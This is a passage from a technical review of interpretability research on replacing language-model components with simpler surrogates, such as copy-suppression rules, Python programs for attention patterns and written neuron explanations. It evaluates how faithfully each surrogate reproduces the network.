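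Copy suppression accounts for some of this. In the intact model, head 10.7 detects the prediction of "John" and lowers it, though not by enough to change the answer. Deleting the copying heads leaves much less of a prediction to suppress, so head 10.7 stops lowering it and "John" regains some of its lead. McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's contribution to that lead before and after the deletion, and found that head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total compensation. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while other heads are copying it, and start copying it themselves when those heads are removed.

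Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text. They applied resampling ablation to one head at a time in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers. It was rarely complete, varied a great deal from token to token, and sometimes overshot, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

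Part of the effect comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model calculates the logits, rather than from other components taking over. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other components' support for the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

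These problems affect any score that uses deletion as its zero point. Self-repair reduces the measured increase in loss from deletion, so it lowers a surrogate's score just as a milder ablation would. Later components may also compensate for a surrogate's mistakes, making it look more accurate than it is. On inputs where later components overcompensate for the deletion, the ablated loss falls below the original loss and the score is no longer meaningful.

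The 76.9% figure avoids most of this, because McDougall and colleagues altered only the head's direct effect. Later components still received its normal output, so they had nothing to compensate for. The score therefore ignores whatever head 10.7 does through those components, but this is probably a small omission, since removing the indirect effects raised the loss by less than 0.002. About half of that increase came through head 11.10, which suppresses too much when its input carries no sign that 10.7 has already acted.

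### Later tests of copy suppression

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, made some progress on how strongly head 10.7 suppresses. They used the same name-completion task, but instead of deleting the copying heads, they turned two of them down gradually. They took pairs of prompts with the names exchanged and moved the heads' output in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value on the other prompt (λ = −1). Head 10.7's contribution to the right name's lead closely followed a straight line:

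contribution = constant − 0.886 × λ

Taking the copying heads from normal to neutral therefore raises head 10.7's contribution by about 0.9 logits. Its slope was seven times as steep as any other tested head's. At least in this task, the strength of the suppression changes roughly in proportion to the signal it opposes. The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker, because the extra test points all lay between the points used for fitting, where many smooth curves would have fit about as well.

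Ahmad and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition that was present before the deletion, rather than a reaction to damage. Deletion just removes what was being opposed. They also found that the amount of signal mean ablation removes varies widely between prompts. For one of the two copying heads, it pushed the signal outside its normal range in 40% of the prompt pairs.

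*Tracing Facts or just Copies* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether heads like 10.7 suppress copying in general or only the copying of false statements. The study gave GPT-2 prompts that state a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then repeat the sentence without its last word. The model normally repeated the falsehood, giving the true answer for only 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the attention that heads 10.7 and 11.10 paid to the false word by ten raised this to 5,274. But when the prompt stated the truth, the same change lowered the model's accuracy to below 70%. Copy suppression predicts this, since the rule doesn't depend on whether the copied word is true. Three heads in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, showed the same pattern, though how much such heads mattered there depended more on the subject of the question.

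The reason models develop these heads is less clear. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may form to restrain crude copying by earlier layers or to prevent overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) offer some support for the first idea. They tracked how three Pythia models performed on the name-completion task during training. Early on, the models tended to predict the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and the smallest model was correct only 32% of the time. The head that would later suppress that name was giving it less than 1% of its attention. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement the models eventually made.

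That order of events may not hold in every model. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small sorting model in which the copy-suppressing head receives no input from the copying head. The suppressing head therefore can't be detecting and correcting mistaken copies, and it seems instead to make small adjustments to the copying head's effect.

The rule also describes head 10.7 better than it describes similar heads elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues found suppression heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but each had a weaker effect. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the same work, they write that no other head gave as clean a result when they projected its output onto the output directions. Suppression heads in larger models seem to write along other directions too, so restricting their output this way would probably discard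 more of what they do.

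## Python programs in place of attention patterns

The copy-suppression rule described what head 10.7 writes into the residual stream and left its attention weights as the network computed them. Other researchers instead replace a head's attention pattern and leave the rest of the head unchanged. The pattern is easy to replace because in many heads it varies little from text to text.

### Patterns fixed by hand

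Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) used this regularity to simplify translation models in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*. These models have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Each encoder layer had eight heads, which can draw on both earlier and later words, and the researchers fixed the patterns of seven. Three of the patterns put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. The other four spread it more widely, for instance over all tokens further to the left, with nearer ones getting more.

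BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. From English to German, the model scored 25.02 with eight learned heads and 24.63 with seven of them fixed. From German to English, the scores were 30.99 and 30.61. Models with one learned head and no fixed ones scored 23.87 and 30.17, so adding seven fixed heads gave 66% and 54% of the improvement from adding seven learned ones. Fixing the eighth head as well changed almost nothing. With little training data, fixed patterns scored higher than learned ones, by 3 BLEU from Vietnamese to English.

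Raganato and colleagues trained each model from scratch with the patterns already in place. The other layers learned to work around them, so this wasn't a substitution test. The decoder seems to have compensated for a weak encoder. When the researchers deleted the one learned head, the score fell by less than 1 BLEU in models with a six-layer decoder, but by 2.2 and 4.1 in models with a one-layer decoder. A translation model can therefore work without flexible attention in its encoder, but this is little evidence of what the heads in an ordinary model do.

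### Constant patterns in trained models

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested fixed attention patterns in models already trained with ordinary attention. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of language models that read a whole text at once. For each head, they averaged the attention pattern over many texts and used that average for every input. Words still exchanged information, but each position drew on the same other positions whatever the words were.

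They froze the altered model and trained a small classifier on top of it for each of six tasks. Replacing every pattern in the model lowered the scores by 8% on average and by no more than 20%. Replacing half of them usually made little difference. For one version of RoBERTa, they also compared constant patterns with zeroing all the heads:

| Task | Original | Constant patterns | Heads zeroed | Fraction recovered |
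|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Find names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Judge whether a review is positive | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Recognize paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

The last column applies the usual formula to task scores instead of losses, and its values are approximate because the scores have only two decimals. Constant patterns are nearly enough for finding names, where the model can usually identify a name from the neighboring words. They recover much less of the performance when the model must compare two sentences, even though the raw score on paraphrases drops by only 0.03.

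The 8% figure probably understates the damage from using constant patterns, since each altered model got a newly trained classifier that could adapt to it. The damage was greater on predicting masked words, the task these models were originally trained on. Their loss rose by 1 to 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.7 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialization in that task, because the loss of ELECTRA, a similar model trained on a different task, rose by only 0.44. They also found that better models lost more performance.

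An average over thousands of texts doesn't explain what a head does with any one of them. If a network still performs well when this average replaces the head's attention pattern, the test may show only that performance on that task depended little on how the head's attention varies from text to text.

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) later measured how much retraining can make up for a poor replacement. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Small and gave constant patterns to the 25% of heads whose patterns varied least. Doing this halfway through training raised the final perplexity by 0.77%, while doing it after training raised perplexity by 8.2%. In one comparison of midway replacements, five kinds of fixed pattern, including one generated at random, each raised perplexity by between 0.66% and 0.78%, which suggests that a network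 that keeps learning can adapt to almost any pattern.

### How a language model writes the programs

A constant pattern ignores the text, but a program can take it into account. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas tried to write a Python program for the pattern of every head in four pretrained models. Michaud and colleagues' system had derived code from the internal states of small recurrent networks. Here a language model guesses the code from examples, and the researchers check the guess:

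1. They run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories, and record each head's attention patterns.
2. They keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them as pairs of tokens, each with its weight. This list goes into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude writes a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a complete table of weights.
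3. They run the function and score how well its tables match the real ones. A function that crashes scores zero. They then show Claude the sentences where the match was best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns, and ask for one revision.
4. They keep whichever version fits held-out stories better.

The result was 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT-base (144 heads), GPT-2 Small (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3B (672). Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates in total, for about $150.

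*Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments* (Hayes, Andreas and Li), from an earlier stage of the project, gives three short examples of such programs. The first puts each token's weight on the token after it. The second divides the weight equally among the punctuation marks still to come in the sentence, or puts it on the current token if none are left. The third runs a grammar parser and links each word with the words that depend on it, such as a verb with its subject.

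All three programs are easy to read, but the third relies heavily on the parser, which is itself a trained neural network. A reader learns from the program that the head follows grammatical links, but has to trust the parser to find them.

### Scoring the overlap

To compare a program's table with the real one, Hayes, Li and Andreas use intersection over union:

overlap = (sum of the smaller weight in each cell) / (sum of the larger weight in each cell)

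Identical tables score 100%, and tables that never put weight in the same cell score 0%. Here is an invented head on a three-token text, with a program that always puts all the weight on the first token:

| Position | Head's weights | Program's weights | Sum of smaller | Sum of larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

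The overlap is 2.4 / 3.6, or 67%, although the program puts 80% of the weight (2.4 out of 3) in the right place. The overlap is lower because misplaced weight counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it shouldn't be. In general, a program that places a share *s* of the weight correctly scores s / (2 − s), so an overlap of 69% means that about 82% of the weight is in the right place.

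The paper gives several figures for how well the programs fit. In the October 2026 version, the main text reports mean overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, using the best available program for each head. The abstract gives a median of at most 70%, and an appendix gives 61% and 67%. The figures in earlier versions are different. Only the main-text means cover all three models, but they are weak support for the paper's suggestion that larger models are easier to fit, because the appendix reverses the ranking and describes Llama-3B's scores as moderate next to GPT-2's. BERT fits worst in both the main text and the appendix. Hayes and colleagues suspect that its patterns are more complicated because its heads can draw on words in both directions.

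A high overlap can also be misleading, because the score counts all attention weight equally. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. The weights in each row must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero in every head, and the model's performance hardly changed. Weight on the first token therefore seems to contribute very little to a head's output. If that is true of the invented head above, the program's 67% comes from weight that barely affects the output, and the program fails to reproduce the weight that does.

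### Replacing heads with programs

In the more important test, Hayes, Li and Andreas run the original model without retraining it, but in each chosen head they replace the computed attention pattern with the one that head's program produces. They replace the heads in order of how well the programs fit, starting with the best.

Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, a rise in loss of about 0.15. Claude had written the programs using text from the same collection, so this tests them on familiar material. Programs that overlapped more with the heads' attention patterns generally raised perplexity less.

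To test on unfamiliar material, the researchers used six sets of multiple-choice questions on science and common sense. Scores held up until programs had replaced roughly 30% to 40% of the heads. From this they conclude that their method can almost completely capture the function of up to 30% to 40% of heads.

Two controls replaced heads in the same order. In one, each head received a program from the wrong category, such as a program about grammar for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before 10% of the heads had been replaced. The choice of program clearly matters, but this is a weak baseline. Many of the heads replaced early are first-token heads that normally write very little. The wrong program moves their attention onto ordinary words, and they probably begin writing large, irrelevant vectors into the residual stream. The other control showed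 that it would be better for the heads to do nothing.

### Deleting the same heads

The other control was zero ablation: deleting the heads outright, in the same order.

On the multiple-choice questions, scores were about the same whether heads were deleted or replaced with programs, until roughly half of the heads were affected in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Beyond that, the programs did better. This undercuts the claim about 30% to 40% of heads, at least for GPT-2, because its scores held up over that range even when the heads were deleted. In terms of the fraction-recovered formula, deletion did almost no damage for the programs to recover.

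Perplexity distinguishes the programs from deletion more clearly than multiple-choice scores do. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no visible difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Multiple-choice scores are a cruder measure because they change only when the model's preferred answer does. The programs in GPT-2 evidently do something that deletion doesn't, but until half the heads are replaced, the effect is too small to change the answers.

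Hayes and colleagues interpret the results similarly. They think the heads at the top of the list are largely attention sinks, which the network can do without, and that the programs' advantage comes from the heads further down. The order of replacement makes this likely. A pattern that always goes to the first token is about the easiest to write a program for, so those heads get high overlaps and are replaced first.

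Other studies of attention sinks mostly support this. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting a head with a high first-token score consistently had little effect on a broad multiple-choice exam. The score isn't a reliable guide for every model, though. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) started from the same score and found that model families other than GPT-2 and Llama needed different ones. In models that handle sound and video as well as text, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that deleting some heads improved performance, while deleting others with similar scores clearly harmed it. The three models in the replacement test belong to the GPT-2 and Llama families, where a high first-token score is a fairly good sign that a head is dispensable.

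The best evidence for the programs comes from the later replacements, where deletion does more harm than the programs do. In GPT-2, however, benchmark scores have also fallen by that point. Hayes, Li and Andreas attribute the decline mainly to heads with poorly fitting programs, and a substantial share of heads have overlaps below 40%.

The replacement test compares the programs with deletion and with wrong programs, but it would also be useful to compare them with each head's own average pattern. When Li, Tai and colleagues put constant patterns into 25% of the heads of a trained model, perplexity rose by 8.2%. They used a different model and different text, and chose heads because their patterns varied little, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 16%. But it suggests that constant patterns would compete well with the programs. If they did as well as the programs in the same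 heads, the parts of the programs that depend on the words would be contributing nothing.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

The program supplies only the attention weights, while the learned value vectors and *W* still determine what the head copies, so the program leaves out much of what people usually want to know about a head. When GPT-2 completes the sentence about John and Mary, the copying heads and head 10.7 all attend to "John", but the copying heads make "John" more likely and head 10.7 makes it less likely. One program could describe both patterns perfectly, and it would pass a substitution test in either kind of head, because each head's learned weights would still produce its usual effect.

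The programs are also limited because they receive only the words, while a real head computes its pattern from the residual stream, which includes the results of earlier layers. Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" in "All's fair in love and war" because earlier layers predict a second one. A program would have to make that prediction itself to reproduce the pattern. Heads that depend on earlier layers like this are probably among those with low overlaps.

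Because the programs read only the original sentence, their attention patterns don't get worse as researchers replace more heads, but the value vectors do, since the network still computes them from the altered residual stream.

### Programs written for other heads

Claude wrote each program from one head's patterns, but the researchers then pooled the programs and gave each head whichever one fitted it best. That program had been written for a different head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. Choosing from the pool raised the mean overlap by 15 percentage points in GPT-2 and 39 in TinyLlama. Subtracting the 39 points from the main-text mean for TinyLlama leaves an overlap of about 35% when each head uses the program Claude wrote for it.

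The replacement test is still valid, because if a program reproduces a head's pattern, it doesn't matter which head it was written for. But the result undermines the idea that the language model identified each head's function from that head's data. Most of the time it produced a poor description of the head it was given, and a search through hundreds of programs found a better one.

The good programs also seem fairly generic. The researchers note that many of the high-scoring ones aren't very complex, and a small set of recurring programs covers nearly all of Llama-3B. This helps readers, who have fewer programs to learn. But if hundreds of heads share a program for attending to the first token, the program can't explain how those heads differ. The researchers acknowledge substantial differences within each category, including heads that usually attend to the first token but occasionally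 do something else. That occasional behavior may be the reason the head exists, yet it barely affects the average overlap.

### Replacing the rest of the head as well

The more recent *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the parts that the Python programs leave to the network, converting two small text classifiers entirely into logic. Each token is in one of a limited number of states. At every layer, rules set its new state based on its current state and the tokens that the attention heads select. After the last layer, the classifier scores each possible answer by adding up weighted votes from the conditions that hold for the text.

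Two ways of selecting tokens were tested on the task of labeling the emotion in a tweet. The first gives each token a whole-number score from small lookup tables and keeps the tokens that score close to the highest. The second uses a yes-or-no rule for each pair of tokens, which is more like a readable program. The baseline was a fitted model that only counts words and ignores their order.

| Classifier | Original network | Score tables | Yes-or-no rules | Word counts |
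|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 74.7% | 67.7% | 56.4% | 64.0% |
| BERT, first six layers | 80.0% | 71.1% | 61.8% | 63.8% |

With score tables, the logic version of DistilGPT2 recovers about 35% of the original network's advantage over counting words, and the BERT version recovers about 45%. With yes-or-no rules, both do worse than counting words. On four other language tasks, the DistilGPT2 version with score tables beats counting words by 2 points on average, while the original network beats it by 11.

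Much of the accuracy loss came from replacing so many layers. Converting only the top layer of the BERT classifier lowered average accuracy across the five tasks from 80.9% to 78.5%. Converting all six layers lowered it to 70.9%, even though the researchers had refitted the rules so that each layer could adjust to errors from earlier layers.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of whether the logic matches the network. Li, Fan and colleagues fitted the rules only on training examples that the network had classified correctly, to avoid copying its mistakes. This improves the classifier but makes it a less faithful copy. On the emotion task, the DistilGPT2 version gave the same answer as the original network for 71.0% of tweets, compared with 65.3% for the word-count model.

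A reader can at least follow the logic one decision at a time. It classifies a tweet from someone "so exhausted I could cry" as sadness, mostly because one attention head selects "exhausted" and "cry". But each condition covers a group of words. One of the three strongest conditions groups "exhausted" with "feel" and "alone", another groups it with "heart" and "lost", and 61 conditions in total hold for this short tweet.

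## Written explanations in place of neuron activations

A plain English sentence would be easier to understand than sixty-one logical conditions for one short tweet. If a sentence such as "active on words about tiredness" accurately describes a neuron, someone who has read only that sentence should be able to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of a new text. Researchers can then feed those predictions into the network in place of the neuron's real activations. A computer can't run an English sentence the way it runs a Python program, so a second language model, the *simulator*, reads the sentence and makes the predictions.

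### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes their procedure. GPT-4 received five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron was most active, along with the activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description. Then, given only that description and some new excerpts, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on every token, again from 0 to 10. The neuron's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

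Bills and colleagues also ran a substitution test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the gold standard of the two. The researchers put the predicted activations into the network and calculated the fraction recovered, with mean ablation as the zero point. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, instead of loss. The test took a lot of computation, so they mostly reported the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy.

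Correlation is a less strict test in one way, because it ignores scale. If every prediction is ten times the true activation, the correlation is perfect, but a network that received those predictions would get ten times the normal signal.

In a summary under the same title, OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147. One likely cause of the low scores is that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits. When the researchers searched the same layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718.

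### Errors in the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, a language model listed words and phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for other places where the neuron was active.

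The neuron was active on only 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered only 50% of the cases in which the neuron was active. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't go with fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1).

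Huang and colleagues describe how a bad explanation can score so well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score came from ten excerpts, the five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the random five does. The explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

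The explanations are also often ambiguous. More than 30% of those in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to". An explanation like "mentions of pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food, or only the ingredients of pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, since a program has a definite meaning.

They also tested whether the neurons carried the information their explanations described. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this kind, neurons chosen by their explanations did little better than random ones, and they found no task where changing a single neuron had the expected effect. This is a demanding test for explanations that describe only when a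 neuron is active, not how later layers use it. But if no single neuron matters much, a stricter substitution test has to replace many at once.

### Rewriting one layer of Pythia

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this for an entire MLP layer, the sixth in Pythia 160M, a small language model with 160 million parameters. To avoid polysemantic neurons, they first replaced the layer with a transcoder, a sparse layer trained to imitate it. Their transcoder has 32,768 latents, of which only the 32 most active are used at each token:

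output = W₂ × TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip × x + b₂

Here *x* is the layer's input. The encoder, W₁x + b₁, calculates how active each latent should be, and TopK sets all but the 32 largest values to zero. The transcoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's fixed vector in W₂ and adds the result to the output. The *skip connection*, W_skip × x, is a linear path that bypasses the latents.

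Paulo and Belrose replaced only the encoder with written explanations:

1. A language model reads texts in which a latent is active and writes a one-sentence explanation. For this step they used an existing pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).
2. The simulator, Llama 3 8B, receives the explanation and a passage of text, and rates from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token fits. The researchers average the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that Llama gives each one.
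3. They rescale the ratings so that each latent is active about as often, and about as strongly, as it really is.
4. They keep the 32 highest values, multiply them by the vectors in W₂, add the skip connection, and let the rest of Pythia run.

The simulator has to make a separate prediction for every latent on every token, so testing 10,000 tokens took about 327 million predictions. The explanations describe only when each latent is active. Each latent's contribution to the output is still a learned vector, much as the Python programs for attention patterns left the value vectors in place. The simulator also has about 50 times as many parameters as Pythia, so even a successful rewrite would have depended on a much larger network that nobody fully understands.

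### What happened to Pythia's loss

Paulo and Belrose express the damage by finding an earlier stage of Pythia's own training with the same loss:

| Version of Pythia 160M | Share of training data at which the original had the same loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | about 25% |
| Transcoder with all latents simulated | 10–15% |
| Layer's output set to zero | about the same as simulating all latents |
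| All latents simulated, without rescaling | hardly trained at all |

The first row shows that much of the damage came before anyone wrote an explanation. Simulating the latents then removed the remaining benefit of the transcoder, leaving the fraction recovered close to 0% when measured against zero ablation. Zero ablation is usually a lenient baseline, so mean ablation would probably have given a negative score.

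The paper describes the deletion baseline both as setting the layer's output to zero and as using a simulator that marks every latent inactive. These differ because the skip connection's linear path still contributes to the output when every latent is inactive. In either case, the simulated latents added almost nothing useful.

Replacing fewer latents didn't help much. When the researchers simulated only the latents with the best-scoring explanations and left the others with their real activations, the loss was only slightly better than with the same latents set to zero. When they chose the latents at random, it was worse. Without rescaling, they couldn't simulate even 20% of the latents without ruining the model's performance.

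They repeated the experiment with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the same layer and got similar results. The autoencoder alone reduced Pythia's performance to the level it had reached after about 10% of its training data.

These figures may understate the worst failures. Paulo and Belrose report the median change in loss, because a few tokens had extremely large changes that would have dominated an average.

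### Why 99% accuracy would not be enough

*Specificity* is the share of inactive latents that the simulator correctly marks as inactive, and *sensitivity* is the share of active latents that it correctly marks as active. At any token, 32,736 of the 32,768 latents are inactive, so even a specificity of 99% would produce about 327 false alarms, against only 32 latents that should be active. The measured specificity was around 80%.

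| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of flagged latents that are really active, if the simulator finds all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 3,274 | 1% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |

TopK keeps only 32 of the flagged latents, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the correctly flagged ones have to be rated higher than thousands of false alarms. Each false alarm that TopK keeps adds to the output a vector that has nothing to do with the text.

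Less compute-intensive tests of explanations hide this problem. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a common one called *detection*, in which a language model decides only whether a latent is active anywhere in an excerpt. Paulo and Belrose used detection to rank their explanations, with 100 excerpts on which the latent was active and 100 on which it wasn't. A language model with 80% specificity wrongly marks the latent as active on 20 of the 100 inactive excerpts, which looks respectable. But in the network, inactive latents outnumber active ones by about a thousand to one, so the same error rate would produce about 200 false positives for every active latent.

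### How rescaling trades false alarms for misses

The rescaling step, *quantile normalization*, ranks the simulator's ratings for each latent and replaces them with values of the same rank from the latent's real distribution, so the highest ratings become the highest real activations. Since each latent is inactive on nearly every token, nearly all the ratings become zero.

An average latent is active on about 10 of every 10,000 tokens. Suppose the simulator finds 5 of those 10 and also gives false alarms on 20% of the other tokens, or about 2,000. Rescaling keeps roughly the 10 highest ratings and sets the rest to zero, which removes at least 99% of the false alarms. But it keeps the 5 correct detections only if their ratings are among those 10. If the simulator rated them no higher than the false alarms, rescaling would probably remove all 5.

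In practice, correct detections tend to get somewhat higher ratings, which is why rescaling helps at all. Paulo and Belrose describe the simulator as not specific enough before rescaling and not sensitive enough afterwards. Rescaling can change how many tokens a latent is active on, but not which tokens the simulator ranks highest.

The result also depends on the amount of data. The researchers estimated each latent's real distribution from 10 million tokens, but were able to collect only 10,000 simulated ratings per latent, so the cutoff for an average latent depended on about ten ratings. With 1,000 tokens the results were much worse. When the researchers instead took the real distribution from the test tokens themselves, the rewritten model did better than deletion. They expect that 100,000 simulated ratings per latent would give a similar improvement without using the test tokens this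 way, but that would have taken more than three billion predictions. The failure to beat deletion may therefore be partly due to having too few simulated ratings, although the better result used information about the test tokens that a normal surrogate wouldn't have.

### Vague explanations or a weak reader

Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the explanations for not being precise enough about when a latent is inactive. This is plausible because the explaining model is given texts in which the latent is active and describes what they have in common. "Words about food" may be true of all of them, even if the latent responds only to food in restaurant reviews. No simulator can recover a restriction that the explanation leaves out. The researchers suggest showing the explaining model pairs of very similar latents, so that it has to describe how they differ.

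The other possibility, which also has some support, is that the explanations were adequate but Llama 3 8B used them poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report that in the GPT-2 work, larger simulators made better predictions but still did worse than people. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* also warns that simulation needs fairly large models to give meaningful results.

Paulo and Belrose tested the reader more directly in a companion post for EleutherAI, their research group. They used a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, with a sparse autoencoder of about 131,000 latents, around 50 of them active at each token. Llama 3.1 8B identified 42% of the active latents from their explanations. The 70-billion-parameter version identified 44% and was only slightly better overall at telling active latents from inactive ones. Fine-tuning the smaller model reduced false alarms, but it also lowered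 the share of active latents identified from 34% to 28% on one set of explanations.

Telling the smaller model how well each explanation had scored on a simpler test helped most, raising sensitivity to 57% or 58%. The explanations stayed the same, so some of the earlier misses must have come from how the model used them. A reader who knows that an explanation is reliable can apply it more confidently.

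False alarms remained the larger problem. Specificity was about 90%, so the simulator wrongly flagged roughly 13,000 latents at each token. Even when the researchers counted only predictions made with more than 99.9% confidence, it flagged about 170 latents, and these almost never included a truly active one. Missing active latents did less harm. When the researchers kept the real activations of only the most active 20% of the active latents, KL divergence stayed on the same order of magnitude as when they kept all of them. A simulator could therefore miss most of the active latents and still preserve a good deal of the model's behavior, provided it found the strongest ones and raised very few false alarms.

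It would also have to predict how strongly each latent is active. Even for latents the researchers already knew were active, the predicted strengths correlated with the real ones at only about 0.2.

This evidence suggests that both the explanations and the reader contributed to the failure, and that the explanations probably contributed more. But both readers were Llama models that are now far behind the best available.

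### Later explanations and trained readers

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Pythia experiment with a much stronger simulator or more precise explanations. The original result holds for short explanations read by an 8-billion-parameter model, and it is unknown how well a current model would do.

Later work has mostly tried to improve how explanations are written. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for instance, filters its examples with a language model instructed to be wary of vague descriptions such as "things" or "important words". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether replacing an activation would change a model's answer. Training helped, and Qwen3-8B was better than the other models at explaining Qwen3-8B.

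A larger change is to train the writer and the reader together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector from the residual stream and describes it in up to about 500 tokens of text. The second receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as:

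variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

During this joint training, the scores rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 in three Claude models. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be carried by the text's ordinary meaning rather than by a private code between the two copies. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks for such a code by comparing the original reader's score with that of a separately trained one.

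These scores are much better than any in the Pythia experiment, but the task is easier in one important way. Paulo and Belrose's simulator had to predict activations on new text from one fixed sentence per latent. In a natural language autoencoder, the writer receives each token's activation and writes a new description of it. The description compresses an activation that the network has already computed, so it can't replace the components that computed it.

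Variance explained also measures how well the activation is reconstructed, not how the network behaves. The closest thing to a substitution test in this work involved a rhyme. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description of its activation to refer to a mouse. Replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text didn't change the rhyme. Adding the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions worked about half the time. In Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning of the rhyme, direct replacement consistently produced "mouse".

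The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to reliably show which claims were false.

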